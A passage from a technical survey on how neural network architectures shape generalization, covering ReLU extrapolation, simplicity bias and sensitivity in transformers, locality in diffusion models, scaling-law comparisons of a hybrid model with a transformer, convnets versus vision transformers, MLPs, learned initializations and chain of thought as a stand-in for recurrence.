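The match at 3π/2 is a coincidence. More units would improve the fit inside the interval, but the curve would still continue past it in a straight line, with a slope close to −1.

More training data from the same interval does not solve this problem either. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted x² with networks of 12 ReLUs. Going from 5 to 150 training points cut the error inside the range from 0.399 to 0.052, but the number of kinks in use rose only from 10 to 12. The extra data mainly improved the kinks' positions.

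Any ReLU network with finitely many units eventually becomes linear, but this could in principle happen far from the training data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that it happens quickly. Their theorem covers an extremely wide network with two layers, trained by gradient descent with very small steps. Let v be any direction and x₀ = tv a point along it. As t grows,

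[f(x₀ + hv) − f(x₀)] / h → βᵥ,

so the slope approaches a constant βᵥ, and the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/t. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, straight lines fitted the predictions outside the training range almost perfectly (R² above 0.99).

These networks therefore fail to extrapolate most curved functions, but they can extrapolate linear ones if the training data cover every direction from the origin. When Xu and colleagues held one input constant during training or restricted some inputs to negative values, errors outside the training range were much larger. They suggest this is one reason spurious correlations are harmful. For example, if every camel in the training images stands in a desert, the data contain no examples in the direction "camel without desert".

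Networks with other activation functions extrapolate differently. The networks trained from scratch on sin(x) above used tanh units, which level off, so the network that received only x levelled off outside the interval instead of following a line. One can't always infer a network's behaviour from that of a single unit. A GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, goes to zero on one side, but Rocha and colleagues found that a network of GELUs diverged on both sides. Xu's theorem doesn't cover attention or recurrence, so it can't be used to predict how a transformer and Mamba would differ.

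### Building the curved step into the network

Xu and colleagues extended their result to graph neural networks, which work on points joined by links. At each round, such a network applies a small learned network to each neighbour of a point and combines the results. One task is to find the shortest path to each point, for which the standard method repeats the update

dₖ(u) = min over neighbours v of [dₖ₋₁(v) + w(v, u)],

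where w is the length of a link. If u has neighbours at distances 3 and 5, with links of length 4 and 1, its distance is min(7, 6) = 6.

If the graph network combines its neighbours by taking the minimum, the learned part only has to add two numbers. Addition is linear, so the learned part can keep working for much longer links. If the network sums over its neighbours instead, the learned part has to approximate the minimum, which it can do within the training range but not far outside it. In the experiments, graph networks that took the minimum extrapolated much better to unfamiliar graphs and link lengths, although the choice mattered less within the training range.

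The nonlinear step can also be built into the inputs. To predict how bodies move under gravity, a network normally has to learn how the force falls with distance. When the researchers supplied the distance-dependent term for each pair of bodies, the rest of the calculation was close to linear and the network extrapolated better.

They proved that this works for finding the largest number of links at any node in a graph, provided the training graphs are varied enough. For other tasks it remains a hypothesis, supported by experiments with small networks on synthetic problems. The approach also requires the designer to know which operation the task needs.

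### What untrained networks compute

An architecture can also favour some functions over others when the right operation is not built in. One way to measure this preference is to set a network's weights at random and examine the function it computes. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, did this for many small feedforward networks. They evaluated each network on a grid of inputs, split the result into waves of different frequencies and computed

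complexity = Σ k·aₖ / Σ aₖ,

where aₖ is the strength of the wave with frequency k. A function with strengths of 0.9 at frequency 1 and 0.1 at frequency 10 has a complexity of 1.9. One with equal strengths at all frequencies from 1 to 10 has a complexity of 5.5.

Nearly all random ReLU networks computed simple functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh or sine units, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, pushed networks towards simple functions, and layer normalization, which rescales internal vectors to a standard size, stopped large weights from raising complexity. Multiplying internal signals together, as attention does, pushed networks towards complex functions. In these experiments, widening a network let it represent more functions but did not change how complex its functions tended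 to be.

The preference carried over to training. In a task based on modular addition, ReLU networks fitted the training data perfectly but generalized only on the easiest of three versions. Some networks with other activation functions generalized on all three once the researchers had tuned the scale of their internal signals. The starting weights were not the cause. When Teney and colleagues started a network with a simplicity bias from weights that computed a complex function, training still did not end in a complex solution. (Weights learned in earlier training are a separate matter.)

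To test a larger model, the study generated text from untrained copies of GPT-2, each with new random weights. The sequences were fairly repetitive. Changing the activation function to ReLU made the output simpler, while tanh or sine made it more complex. Transformers therefore do not all share one fixed bias, because changing a single component can shift it. This test covered only untrained models, and the trained networks in the study were small.

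### Parity, majority and sensitivity

One way to compare transformers and recurrent models is by how much their outputs depend on single symbols. The sensitivity of a function at an input is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped alone, and its average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs.

In a string of three bits, flipping any bit changes the parity, so parity has an average sensitivity of 3. For majority, which is whether the string has more 1s than 0s, no single flip changes the answer for 000 or 111. For each of the other six strings, two of the three flips change it, so the average is 12/8 = 1.5. The gap widens with length. At 101 bits, parity has an average sensitivity of 101 and majority about 8, because most long strings are not close to a tie.

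In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) found that transformers with random weights computed less sensitive functions than LSTMs with random weights. The difference was large when they drew the weights from a wide range, but smaller with the usual starting weights. The difference remained after they trained both designs to fit random labels perfectly.

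Which preference works better depends on the task. On the parity of all 40 bits in a string, LSTMs generalized easily and transformers struggled. When the answer was the parity of four fixed positions out of 40, the transformers generalized, even with 5 to 20 percent of the training labels wrong. The LSTMs fitted the training data perfectly but stayed near chance on new strings. Bhattamishra and colleagues could not explain why the LSTMs failed, and they caution that low sensitivity does not directly explain the transformers' success.

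Two of their other results limit the conclusion. Transformers and LSTMs performed similarly on related tasks with strings of varying length, and on two sets of film reviews, the transformers did not consistently end with lower sensitivity than the LSTMs. The models in the bit-string experiments had at most six layers and were at most 256 units wide.

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) describes a mechanism for the transformers' bias. When attention averages over 100 bits, flipping one bit changes the average by only 0.01. To compute parity, the network has to turn this change into the opposite answer, which requires more amplification as the string gets longer. Layer normalization can provide this amplification by dividing by a very small number, but this also amplifies small errors in the weights.

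Hahn and Rofin proved that, for long inputs, even a tiny random change to the weights alters the output by a mean-squared amount of at least about

average sensitivity / n,

where n is the input length and the outputs are +1 and −1. The formula leaves out a correction that becomes small in wide networks. For parity, the bound is 1 at every length. For majority, it is about 0.08 at 101 bits and approaches 0 as strings grow. A transformer that computes parity therefore occupies a very small region of weight space, surrounded by transformers that do not. If training tends to end in regions where small changes matter little, it will usually miss such solutions. This could explain why transformers fail to learn parity even though they can express it.

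In experiments with 4 to 30 bits, trained transformers became more fragile as the input got longer on parity, but hardly at all on majority. When the model wrote out a running parity, each step depended on only two bits, and the fragility largely disappeared, even at lengths of around 300.

The theorem applies to transformers in which every position can read the whole input. Hahn and Rofin leave open whether it holds when each position can read only earlier ones, as in most language models. The theorem also does not describe the course of training, only which solutions are fragile.

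### When a preference for simple functions hurts

Low sensitivity is useful when similar inputs usually have the same answer, as in image classification. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks where this assumption fails. They kept small feedforward networks otherwise unchanged but learned a new activation function for each task, choosing the one that generalized best.

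For image classification, the learned activation function could end up almost identical to a GELU, and it barely improved accuracy. On 16 tabular datasets, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, but learned activation functions closed the gap. In tabular data, a small change in an input, such as a different day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. Learning the activation function also helped when networks had to output an image's class as a number instead of choosing a category.

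Simplicity can also decide which of two cues a network uses. In one test, each training image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, and either could identify the class. ReLU networks used the digit, which was the simpler cue, and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. A different activation function shifted some of the reliance to the photograph, but with enough further training the networks again relied mainly on the digit.

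The largest gains came on 22 algorithmic tasks such as modular addition. Replacing ReLUs with a single activation function learned on all 22 tasks raised average accuracy from 19.9 to 61.5 percent. Because the function was tuned on these same tasks, the gain shows how poorly ReLUs fit them, but not how well the new function would work on others.

*Trapped by simplicity* (2026) describes a similar problem in transformers. When some input bits are wrong, their bias towards less sensitive functions makes certain functions harder to learn. A learner that favoured more sensitive functions could in principle recover them, but LSTMs generally failed on such data, so greater sensitivity alone did not solve the problem.

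*When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) also gives a theoretical case for simplicity. It analyses models that train on many tasks and are biased towards functions built from parities of few bits. Under the paper's assumptions, these models recover the variables that generated the data, even though other solutions fit equally well. Huh and colleagues similarly argue that simplicity drives networks towards a shared representation of the world. But recovery also depends on the architecture, because architectures differ in which functions are simple for them.

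### New images from diffusion models

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, which they learn to do by training on real images with added noise. A model that learned this perfectly could only copy its training images, so a model can produce new images only if it learns imperfectly. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, attribute this imperfection to two properties of convolution, locality and weight sharing.

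Suppose that a noisy image x is a training image scaled by √a, plus noise of variance 1 − a. The ideal model moves x towards a weighted average of all the training images, where image φᵢ has the weight

wᵢ ∝ exp(−‖x − √a·φᵢ‖² / 2(1 − a)).

As x gets closer to one training image, that image's weight grows and pulls x closer, until the result is a copy. With locality, the network applies this rule separately at each pixel and compares only a small patch around it, so distant parts of the picture can move towards different training images. Weight sharing applies the same rule at every position, so a patch from one corner of a training image can appear in another.

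| Constraint on the ideal model | Images it can produce |
|---|---|
| None | Copies of training images |
| Weight sharing | Shifted copies |
| Locality | Mosaics of patches that keep their original positions |
| Both | Mosaics of patches from any position |

The smallest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. Without constraints, the model can produce only these two. With patches of 3 by 3 pixels, it can produce any black-and-white picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch centred on it. Stripes two pixels wide qualify because six of the nine pixels in every patch match the centre, but a single black pixel on white does not, because the other eight pixels in its patch are white. The number of possible pictures grows exponentially with image size.

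Kamb and Ganguli compared this theory with trained convolutional networks by starting both from the same noise. Across four sets of small, simple images, the median r² was between 0.89 and 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. The theory did not predict the images from the architecture alone, because they had measured the patch sizes in the trained networks, but it used no other information about the learned weights. It predicted individual images, including their mistakes. For example, both the theory and the networks produced trousers with three legs, because patches late in the process are less than about five pixels wide and distant parts of a garment develop independently.

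Two convolutional designs, a ResNet and a U-Net, also differed on faces. The ResNet could use at most a 17-by-17 area of each 32-by-32 image at a time, while the U-Net, which also processes the image at coarser resolutions, could use all of it. The U-Net generated better-structured faces, and the version of the theory in which patches keep their positions predicted them better. Position is useful information for faces because eyes and mouths appear in similar places in every training picture.

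Attention connects distant parts of an image and so breaks the assumption of locality. For a pretrained U-Net with attention layers, the theory's predictions still had a median r² of 0.77 on 100 images, compared with 0.48 for a model that copies. The network often seemed to turn part of the predicted mosaic into a coherent object and smooth the background. This suggests that attention adds global structure to local patches, but the model came from another source, so its training may also have differed from that of the purely convolutional networks.

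Locality need not be built into the architecture, either. *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers* (2024) links these models' ability to generalize to mostly local attention patterns, and shows that restricting the reach of attention changes that ability. *Localized Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a paper titled *Locality in image diffusion models emerges from data statistics*. If that title is accurate, different architectures could become local simply because they learn from the same kind of images.

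Training time also matters. In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) point out that a diffusion model trained for long enough on few images starts to copy them. The time this takes is proportional to the number of images, so they think large models avoid copying mainly because training stops early. Architecture may still influence what a model learns before it starts copying, but they held it fixed because controlled comparisons are difficult.

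For models that generate discrete symbols, *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) finds that locality and weight sharing explain new outputs when the noise replaces symbols with random ones. When the noise masks symbols instead, the explanation needs further assumptions about both the architecture and the training.

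## Whether scale and training remove the differences

Many of the differences described so far come from networks with well under a billion weights, and larger models or better training might remove them. One way to find out is to compare how much data two designs need to reach the same performance. Suppose design P reaches some accuracy with 10 million examples and design Q needs 20 million. At a higher accuracy, for which P needs a billion examples, there are three possibilities:

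- The difference vanishes, and Q also needs about a billion.
- It stays as a constant factor, and Q needs 2 billion.
- It widens, and Q needs 10 billion or never gets there.

### What each term of a scaling law would show

A scaling law is a curve fitted to the results of many training runs. The usual form for language models is

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ,

where L is the loss (the average error in predicting the next token), N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. The other two terms are the extra loss from having too few weights and too little data.

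Suppose a design's loss after training on D tokens is E + B/D^β. If two designs differ only in B, the first needs (B₁/B₂)^(1/β) times as much data as the second to reach the same loss, at every scale. If they differ in β, this ratio changes with scale. For example, with equal E and B and exponents of 0.22 and 0.20, the design with the lower exponent needs about 8 times as much data to match the other at a billion tokens, and 16 times as much at a trillion. A design with a higher B and a higher β has a higher loss at first but catches up as data increases. If E differs, the design with the lower E can reach losses that the other cannot reach with any amount of data.

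If one design always needs twice as much data as another to reach the same loss, their loss curves still draw together as data grows, because the data term in each shrinks towards zero. This makes a constant difference in data efficiency easy to mistake for one that vanishes with scale. Loss is also an average over all text, so it can hide a large gap in an ability that matters for few tokens, such as recall.

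### A hybrid and a transformer with 7 billion weights

The most closely matched large comparison is between Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3, a transformer from the same institute. Merrill, Li and colleagues trained the hybrid on about 6 trillion tokens, as many as Olmo 3. They gave it 30 heads per layer instead of 32 so that the two models would have nearly the same size (7.0 and 6.8 billion weights) and training speed.

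The hybrid needed 49 percent fewer training tokens than the transformer Olmo 3 to reach the same score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. It needed 35 percent fewer to reach the same loss on Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. On six other benchmarks, the saving ranged from 19 to 58 percent.

The comparison was imperfect because the hybrid trained on a newer data mix with a different learning-rate schedule, although an early run with the older mix showed similar trends. Olmo 3 uses full attention in only a quarter of its layers, so the result may not apply to transformers that use it in every layer.

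Results were mixed on four tests that the Olmo 3 team had not used during development. The table gives scores after pretraining and after mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data.

| Held-out test | Olmo 3, pretrained | Hybrid, pretrained | Olmo 3, mid-trained | Hybrid, mid-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (harder exam questions) | 31.2 | 35.7 | 36.6 | 43.1 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 48.6 | 52.2 | 65.9 | 68.6 |
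| LBPP (programming) | 6.3 | 2.9 | 17.8 | 17.7 |
| DM Math (mathematics) | 15.7 | 13.2 | 23.8 | 23.7 |

The hybrid was behind on programming and mathematics after pretraining, but mid-training closed both gaps and increased its lead on MMLU Pro. Further training on long inputs then reduced its lead on BBH to 1.2 points.

On the RULER test of long inputs, part of the hybrid's advantage over Olmo 3 came from how the researchers adapted it. When they extended both models to 64,000 tokens in the same way, the hybrid led by 6 points. Removing the hybrid's position codes raised its lead to 14 points, but they did not report results for Olmo 3 with the same change.

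Fine-tuning reversed some of the gains. After training on long worked solutions, the hybrid led Olmo 3 by 5.6 points on MMLU but trailed it by 2 to 3 points on AIME, a mathematics competition. After two more stages, ending with training on pairs of better and worse answers, it scored 10.1 on the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 23.5 for Olmo 3. The training recipe had been developed for Olmo 3, and Merrill, Li and colleagues expect data chosen for the hybrid to help. The hybrid was also unusually sensitive to numerical settings in the software that ran it, possibly because rounding errors build up in the recurrent state. These results therefore can't show whether the architecture or a poorly suited recipe caused the deficit.

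### What the fitted laws can and cannot establish

Merrill, Li and colleagues trained transformers, hybrids and purely recurrent Gated DeltaNet models at seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion weights, to see how the gap changes with scale. They measured each model after five amounts of training, from 10 to 160 tokens per weight, which gave 35 measurements per design. All the models used the same data and optimizer settings, so these comparisons were better controlled than the one at 7 billion weights.

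Fitting all five numbers in the law separately for each design gave statistically indistinguishable exponents. α was 0.25 for the transformer and 0.23 for the hybrid, and β was 0.21 for the transformer and 0.22 for the hybrid. But the uncertainty was large, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 30 to 495 for the transformer's B.

They then fixed both exponents at 0.22 for every design and fitted only E, A and B. This gave a B of 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, with intervals that did not overlap. The implied ratio of data is

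(94.9 / 83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8,

so the transformer needs about 1.8 times as many tokens to bring the data term down to the same value. The difference in loss from this term shrinks from 0.07 at 10 billion tokens to 0.03 at a trillion, while the ratio stays at 1.8.

This figure is less certain than the narrow intervals suggest. Fixing the exponents at one value assumes that the gap does not widen. When the exponents were free, B was almost equal for the transformer (83.5) and the hybrid (81.7), so the hybrid's advantage came from the other terms.

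The fixed-exponent fit also gives the hybrid an E about 0.03 higher, though the intervals overlap. At 7 billion weights and 6 trillion tokens, this difference would cancel the hybrid's advantage in the other two terms and leave the two designs with almost equal losses. The models trained at about that scale had losses of 2.14 for the hybrid and 2.17 for Olmo 3. The law with free exponents predicted both to within 0.3 percent, but it was off by 1.7 percent for the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3, an error about as large as the gap in loss between the designs.

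The next table shows the loss this law projects for each design when compute is divided optimally between weights and data. Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in training. A negative difference means the hybrid has the lower projected loss.

| Compute (operations) | Transformer | Hybrid | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3.57 | 3.46 | −0.19 to −0.05 |
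| 10²⁰ | 2.78 | 2.71 | −0.10 to −0.04 |
| 10²¹ | 2.51 | 2.46 | −0.11 to +0.01 |
| 10²² | 2.31 | 2.27 | −0.14 to +0.06 |
| 10²³ | 2.15 | 2.12 | −0.17 to +0.11 |

From 10²¹ operations upwards, the interval includes zero, so the small runs alone cannot establish that the hybrid stays ahead.

Merrill, Li and colleagues also project that the hybrid's saving in tokens grows from a factor of 1.3 at 1 billion weights to 1.9 at 70 billion. This is weak evidence of a widening gap, because the calculation uses a fixed target loss that a large model reaches quickly. The transformer with 70 billion weights would need only 9 billion tokens, or about one token for every eight weights, which is far outside the range of the experiments. The interval for the projected saving at that size runs from 0.7 to 5.8.

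The large run and the fits are both consistent with a constant factor of roughly 1.5 to 2 in data. Measuring the exponents precisely enough to rule out the alternatives would take matched runs at several larger sizes.

### Why greater expressive power might save data

A hybrid can solve some state-tracking problems that a transformer cannot, but it is not obvious why this should help it answer exam questions. Merrill, Li and colleagues offer an explanation based on an earlier theory of scaling, which treats language modelling as a huge number of separate tasks, a few of them common and most of them rare. A model learns a task once it has trained on enough examples of it, so more data lets it learn rarer tasks, and the average loss falls smoothly.

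They add the assumption that an architecture can express only some of the tasks. For a task it can express, a small part of the network can carry out the general rule. Otherwise, the network has to approximate the rule by memorizing many cases, which may take more examples and more weights. If the fraction of tasks it cannot express is ε, and each of these takes T′ examples instead of T, then B grows by the factor

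1 + ε[(T′/T)ᵝ − 1],

provided the model eventually learns every task equally well. Suppose that a hybrid can express every task, a transformer cannot express one in five, and each of those takes ten times as many examples. With β = 0.22, the transformer's B is 13 percent higher, which is the difference between 83.7 and 94.9. These values only show what the theory would require, since nobody has measured the share of tasks in ordinary text that a transformer cannot express.

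The theory predicts that the exponent stays the same, because it depends only on how quickly tasks become rarer. It also predicts an indirect benefit, because a model that uses fewer weights for one task has more left for others, including tasks that both designs can express.

The main evidence against this account comes from the researchers' own tests of different recurrent layers. The table shows bits per byte, a measure of prediction error (lower is better), averaged over mathematics, code and question answering. NE stands for negative eigenvalues.

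| Design | 60 million | 370 million | 760 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.155 | 0.839 | 0.747 | 0.682 |
| Gated DeltaNet only, with NE | 1.080 | 0.795 | 0.722 | 0.677 |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid, with NE | 1.077 | 0.799 | 0.717 | 0.669 |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid, without NE | 1.086 | 0.828 | 0.714 | 0.667 |
| Mamba-2 hybrid | 1.130 | 0.828 | 0.732 | 0.698 |

Removing negative eigenvalues made almost no difference at the two largest sizes, although in the earlier experiment it cut a small hybrid's accuracy on state-based recall from 100 to 57 percent. If the hybrid needed less data because it could track state, the version without negative eigenvalues should have done worse here too. Merrill, Li and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest that Gated DeltaNet may have some other advantage, or may be more expressive than transformers even without negative eigenvalues.

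Mamba-2 shares the transformer's TC⁰ limit, so the theory gives no reason to expect the Mamba-2 hybrid to outperform the transformer. But the shared limit does not explain why the hybrid was ahead at 760 million parameters and behind at 1 billion.

Training stability is another possible explanation. Olmo 3's gradients, which determine each weight update, spiked more often as training went on. The hybrid had fewer spikes, and their frequency stayed flat. An architecture that trains more smoothly could learn more from the same data without being able to express anything new.

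The transformer's deficit against the hybrid with negative eigenvalues also falls in the table, from 0.078 to 0.013. As with loss, the smaller deficit doesn't mean that the saving in data disappears. The table's columns give nominal sizes. At each size, the designs have the same numbers of layers and heads, but Gated DeltaNet layers contain more weights, so the comparison slightly favours the designs that use them.

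### Rankings that change with size

An earlier survey was much less favourable to alternatives to the transformer. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained more than 100 language models of ten designs, with 15 million to 40 billion weights, and fitted a straight line to each design's performance against compute. The standard transformer's line was the steepest (slope 0.54), though other designs did better at some sizes. The Evolved Transformer, a variant found by automated search, did slightly better than the standard transformer at the smallest size but worse at the largest.

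The Performer, which approximates attention using computation that grows only linearly with input length, had a slope of 0.25. Increasing model size from about 220 million to 740 million weights improved perplexity by 8.4 percent in the transformer and 2.7 percent in the Performer. Tay and colleagues found this worrying for linear-time designs and considered it high-risk to use models that drastically change attention.

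Later linear-time models have not shared the Performer's poor scaling, at least up to 1 billion weights. In the Olmo experiments, Gated DeltaNet without attention predicted text at least as well as the transformer. The Performer's poor scaling was therefore due to its design and not to linear-time processing in general.

Tay and colleagues trained every model in the survey for the same number of steps, so the slopes mostly show the benefit of larger models and cannot separate it from the benefit of more data. They also used one broad training recipe for designs that may need different ones. They say that they scaled up the largest Switch Transformer, which uses only part of its weights for each token, suboptimally.

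Their results also show that a scaling law for loss is not enough to predict performance after fine-tuning. As the MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention with fixed learned mixing, grew from 67 million to 2.9 billion weights, its pretraining loss fell from 2.15 to 1.61. But its fine-tuned score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, fell from 65.4 to 57.3. Over a similar range of sizes, the transformer's score rose from 78.1 to 87.8.

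### Equal accuracy in vision

Early evidence from image classification suggested that transformers had a constant-factor advantage in compute. Dosovitskiy and colleagues, who introduced the vision transformer, found that it needed two to four times less compute than ResNets to reach the same accuracy. Their hybrids of convolution and attention did slightly better than pure transformers at small compute budgets, but this advantage vanished in larger models.

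The gap between transformers and convolutional networks depended on which convolutional network was used. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) introduced ConvNeXt, an updated convolutional design that matched or exceeded the accuracy of similarly sized Swin transformers after pretraining on a large image collection.

Smith, Brock and colleagues (*ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, 2023) then tested convolution with much more compute. They trained NFNets, a 2021 family of purely convolutional networks, on about 4 billion labelled images. On logarithmic scales, the loss fell in a straight line as compute increased, as it does in language models. They then fine-tuned the networks on ImageNet and compared the best one with published results for vision transformers. Compute is given in thousands of core-hours on Google's TPU-v4 chip.

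| Model | Design | Pretraining compute | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280 | 90.45% |

The NFNet reached 90.4 percent with extra augmentation during fine-tuning. Smith, Brock and colleagues conclude that compute and data matter most to the performance of any sensibly designed model. They also conclude that earlier studies gave transformers an advantage by comparing them with old ResNets.

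The evidence for equal accuracy is good but not exact. The transformers were trained on a 3-billion-image version of the dataset, and their compute figures are estimates. NFNets were also optimized for this chip and run less efficiently on others. All four scores are so close that ImageNet may no longer separate strong models. Models with equal accuracy can also differ in how they use shape and texture, as the two CLIP encoders showed.

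Stronger inductive biases may still reduce the amount of data a model needs. *CoAtNet* (2021) combined convolution with attention and scored 88.56 percent on ImageNet, compared with 88.55 percent for a vision transformer more than twice its size that had trained on 23 times as many images. The two models differed in their training recipes and the source of their images, so the architecture can't account for the whole factor of 23. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) found a similar pattern in how closely image models match neural responses in the primate visual system. ResNets and EfficientNets scored higher than vision transformers and ConvNeXt at first, but the scores began to converge as training data increased.

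### Networks with almost no built-in structure

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a more extreme test because it has no built-in assumptions about images. Every unit in its first layer receives every pixel. If the pixels of every image were scrambled in the same way, an MLP would learn equally well, whereas a convolutional network would do much worse. A convolution is a special case of an MLP layer in which most weights are zero and the rest repeat. A sufficiently wide MLP can therefore express anything a convolutional network can, but training may not find the weights to do so.

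In *Scaling MLPs*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) pretrained MLPs with up to 124 million weights on 12 million images. The table compares the results with those of networks trained only on the target dataset. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small images with 10 and 100 classes.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, target data only | 75.4% | 50.4% | 31.7% |
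| MLP, pretrained | 94.2% | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| ResNet-18, target data only | 93.2% | 75.6% | 69.7% |

With pretraining, the MLP overtook the small ResNet on both CIFAR datasets but stayed far behind on ImageNet, partly because objects in ImageNet are often off-centre. Averaging the MLP's predictions over 100 crops of each image raised its ImageNet accuracy to 51.5 percent. The MLP was also given images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, while the ResNet used the original resolution.

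Bachmann and colleagues conclude that scale can compensate for a lack of inductive bias, but their scaling results show that MLPs need more additional data than transformers as compute grows. For an MLP trained with compute C, the best number of weights grew as C^0.35 and the best number of images as C^0.65. With a hundred times more compute, an MLP should have about 5 times as many weights and train on about 20 times as many images, whereas for transformers both should grow about tenfold.

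With data augmentation, an MLP can learn part of the structure that convolution builds in. An MLP pretrained on 12 million images without augmentation reached 69.9 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, less than one trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with augmentation. Augmentation also led the first layer to respond to smaller regions of the image, as convolutional filters do. The MLPs in the study were too small to show whether scale would close the rest of the gap. *Interpolated-MLPs* (2024) describes a way to vary the amount of built-in structure continuously, which would allow a finer test, but its experiments used little compute.

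### Learned starting weights

Training can also give a network an inductive bias through its starting weights. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used meta-learning to find suitable starting weights for 430 small MLPs, convolutional networks, LSTMs and transformers. In each practice task, a network takes one training step on a few examples and is then tested on other examples. An outer training process adjusts the starting weights and step sizes so that that step works better across many tasks.

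In one task, the four designs had to learn a rule such as "red and not striped" from ten labelled pictures. With random starting weights and 200 training steps, accuracy ranged from 77.5 percent for the MLP to 84.2 percent for the convolutional network. With learned starting weights and a single step, the difference almost disappeared, and all four scored between 93.5 and 94.6 percent.

A second task gave a less uniform result. The networks had to sort characters from many alphabets into 20 classes after seeing five examples of each. The last column shows the results when practice tasks came only from ancient alphabets.

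| Design | Random start, 200 steps | Learned start, all training alphabets | Learned start, ancient alphabets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
| Convolutional network | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |

Learned starting weights brought the transformer from 62 points behind the convolutional network to within 5. When those weights were learned from ancient alphabets alone, the gap grew to 34 points. Using only European alphabets barely lowered any architecture's accuracy, even though there were fewer of them, so the kind of alphabet mattered more than the number. Convolution seems to have supplied knowledge about images that the transformer did not learn from the ancient alphabets.

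In the third task, the networks had to infer a function such as "the remainder after dividing by 7" from 20 noisy examples. After training on divisors from 1 to 20, all four designs did well on those divisors, with mean squared errors of at most 0.3 when the numbers were given as images. On divisors from 21 to 40, the errors ranged from 62 to 89. Always guessing the average remainder would give an error of roughly 80, so none of the networks had learned a general rule for remainders.

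The LSTM had the lowest error within the practised range and the highest outside it. It kept fitting curves that resembled the practised divisors, even when the examples clearly matched a different divisor. The bias that made the four designs alike on familiar tasks hurt them on the larger divisors, where all four did worse with learned starting weights than with random weights and ten training steps.

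Bencomo and colleagues conclude that architecture constrains networks only weakly within the range of the practice tasks but matters when they must generalize well beyond it. Their networks had at most eight layers, and large pretrained models start out trained on far broader data. But size alone has not solved the problem in state tracking, where ordinary transformers with up to 7 billion weights stayed near chance on sequences 16 times longer than those in training.

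### Distillation from one architecture into another

Distillation could in principle pass on the teacher network's way of generalizing along with its answers, but the evidence is limited and mixed. Bachmann and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Urban and colleagues in which MLPs remained hard to train well on CIFAR-10 even when they learned from a stronger network's outputs, so imitating those outputs evidently did not give them the benefits of convolution.

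Copying a convolutional network's weights into an MLP worked better. In a 2019 experiment, d'Ascoli and colleagues trained a convolutional network for a while, rewrote it as the equivalent MLP and continued training. The MLP performed well if the convolutional phase had been long enough. The convolutional constraint was therefore needed to find a good solution, but it could be removed once the network had found one.

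Distilling one architecture into another can work only if the new architecture can express the old one's solution. When Bick and colleagues distilled a transformer into a model with no attention heads, the new model kept the original's knowledge but lost much of its ability to recall information from the input, because it had to fit that input into a fixed-size state.

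## Written-out reasoning as a substitute for recurrence

The limits on state tracking in transformers apply to a single pass through the layers. A model that writes a chain of thought makes one pass per token, and each pass can use the tokens that earlier passes produced. The text can therefore partly replace a recurrent state.

### One pass per written token

Within a forward pass, signals only move up through the layers. But the token that a pass produces enters the next pass at the bottom layer, so the whole network can process it. The number of sequential operations therefore grows with the length of the generated text.

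In the shell game, the model can write the whole arrangement after each swap. Balls A to E start in positions 1 to 5.

| Swap | Arrangement the model writes | Position of ball A |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E | 3 |
| 3 and 5 | C B E D A | 5 |
| 2 and 3 | C E B D A | 5 |
| 1 and 5 | A E B D C | 1 |

The model needs one lookup to write each letter. After swapping positions 3 and 5, for example, it writes the third letter by copying the fifth letter of the previous arrangement. A fixed number of layers can do this however many swaps came before, provided the model can find its place in the text. Writing out fifty swaps takes 250 letters. If the question is only about ball A, the model can write just the last column, which takes 50 numbers.

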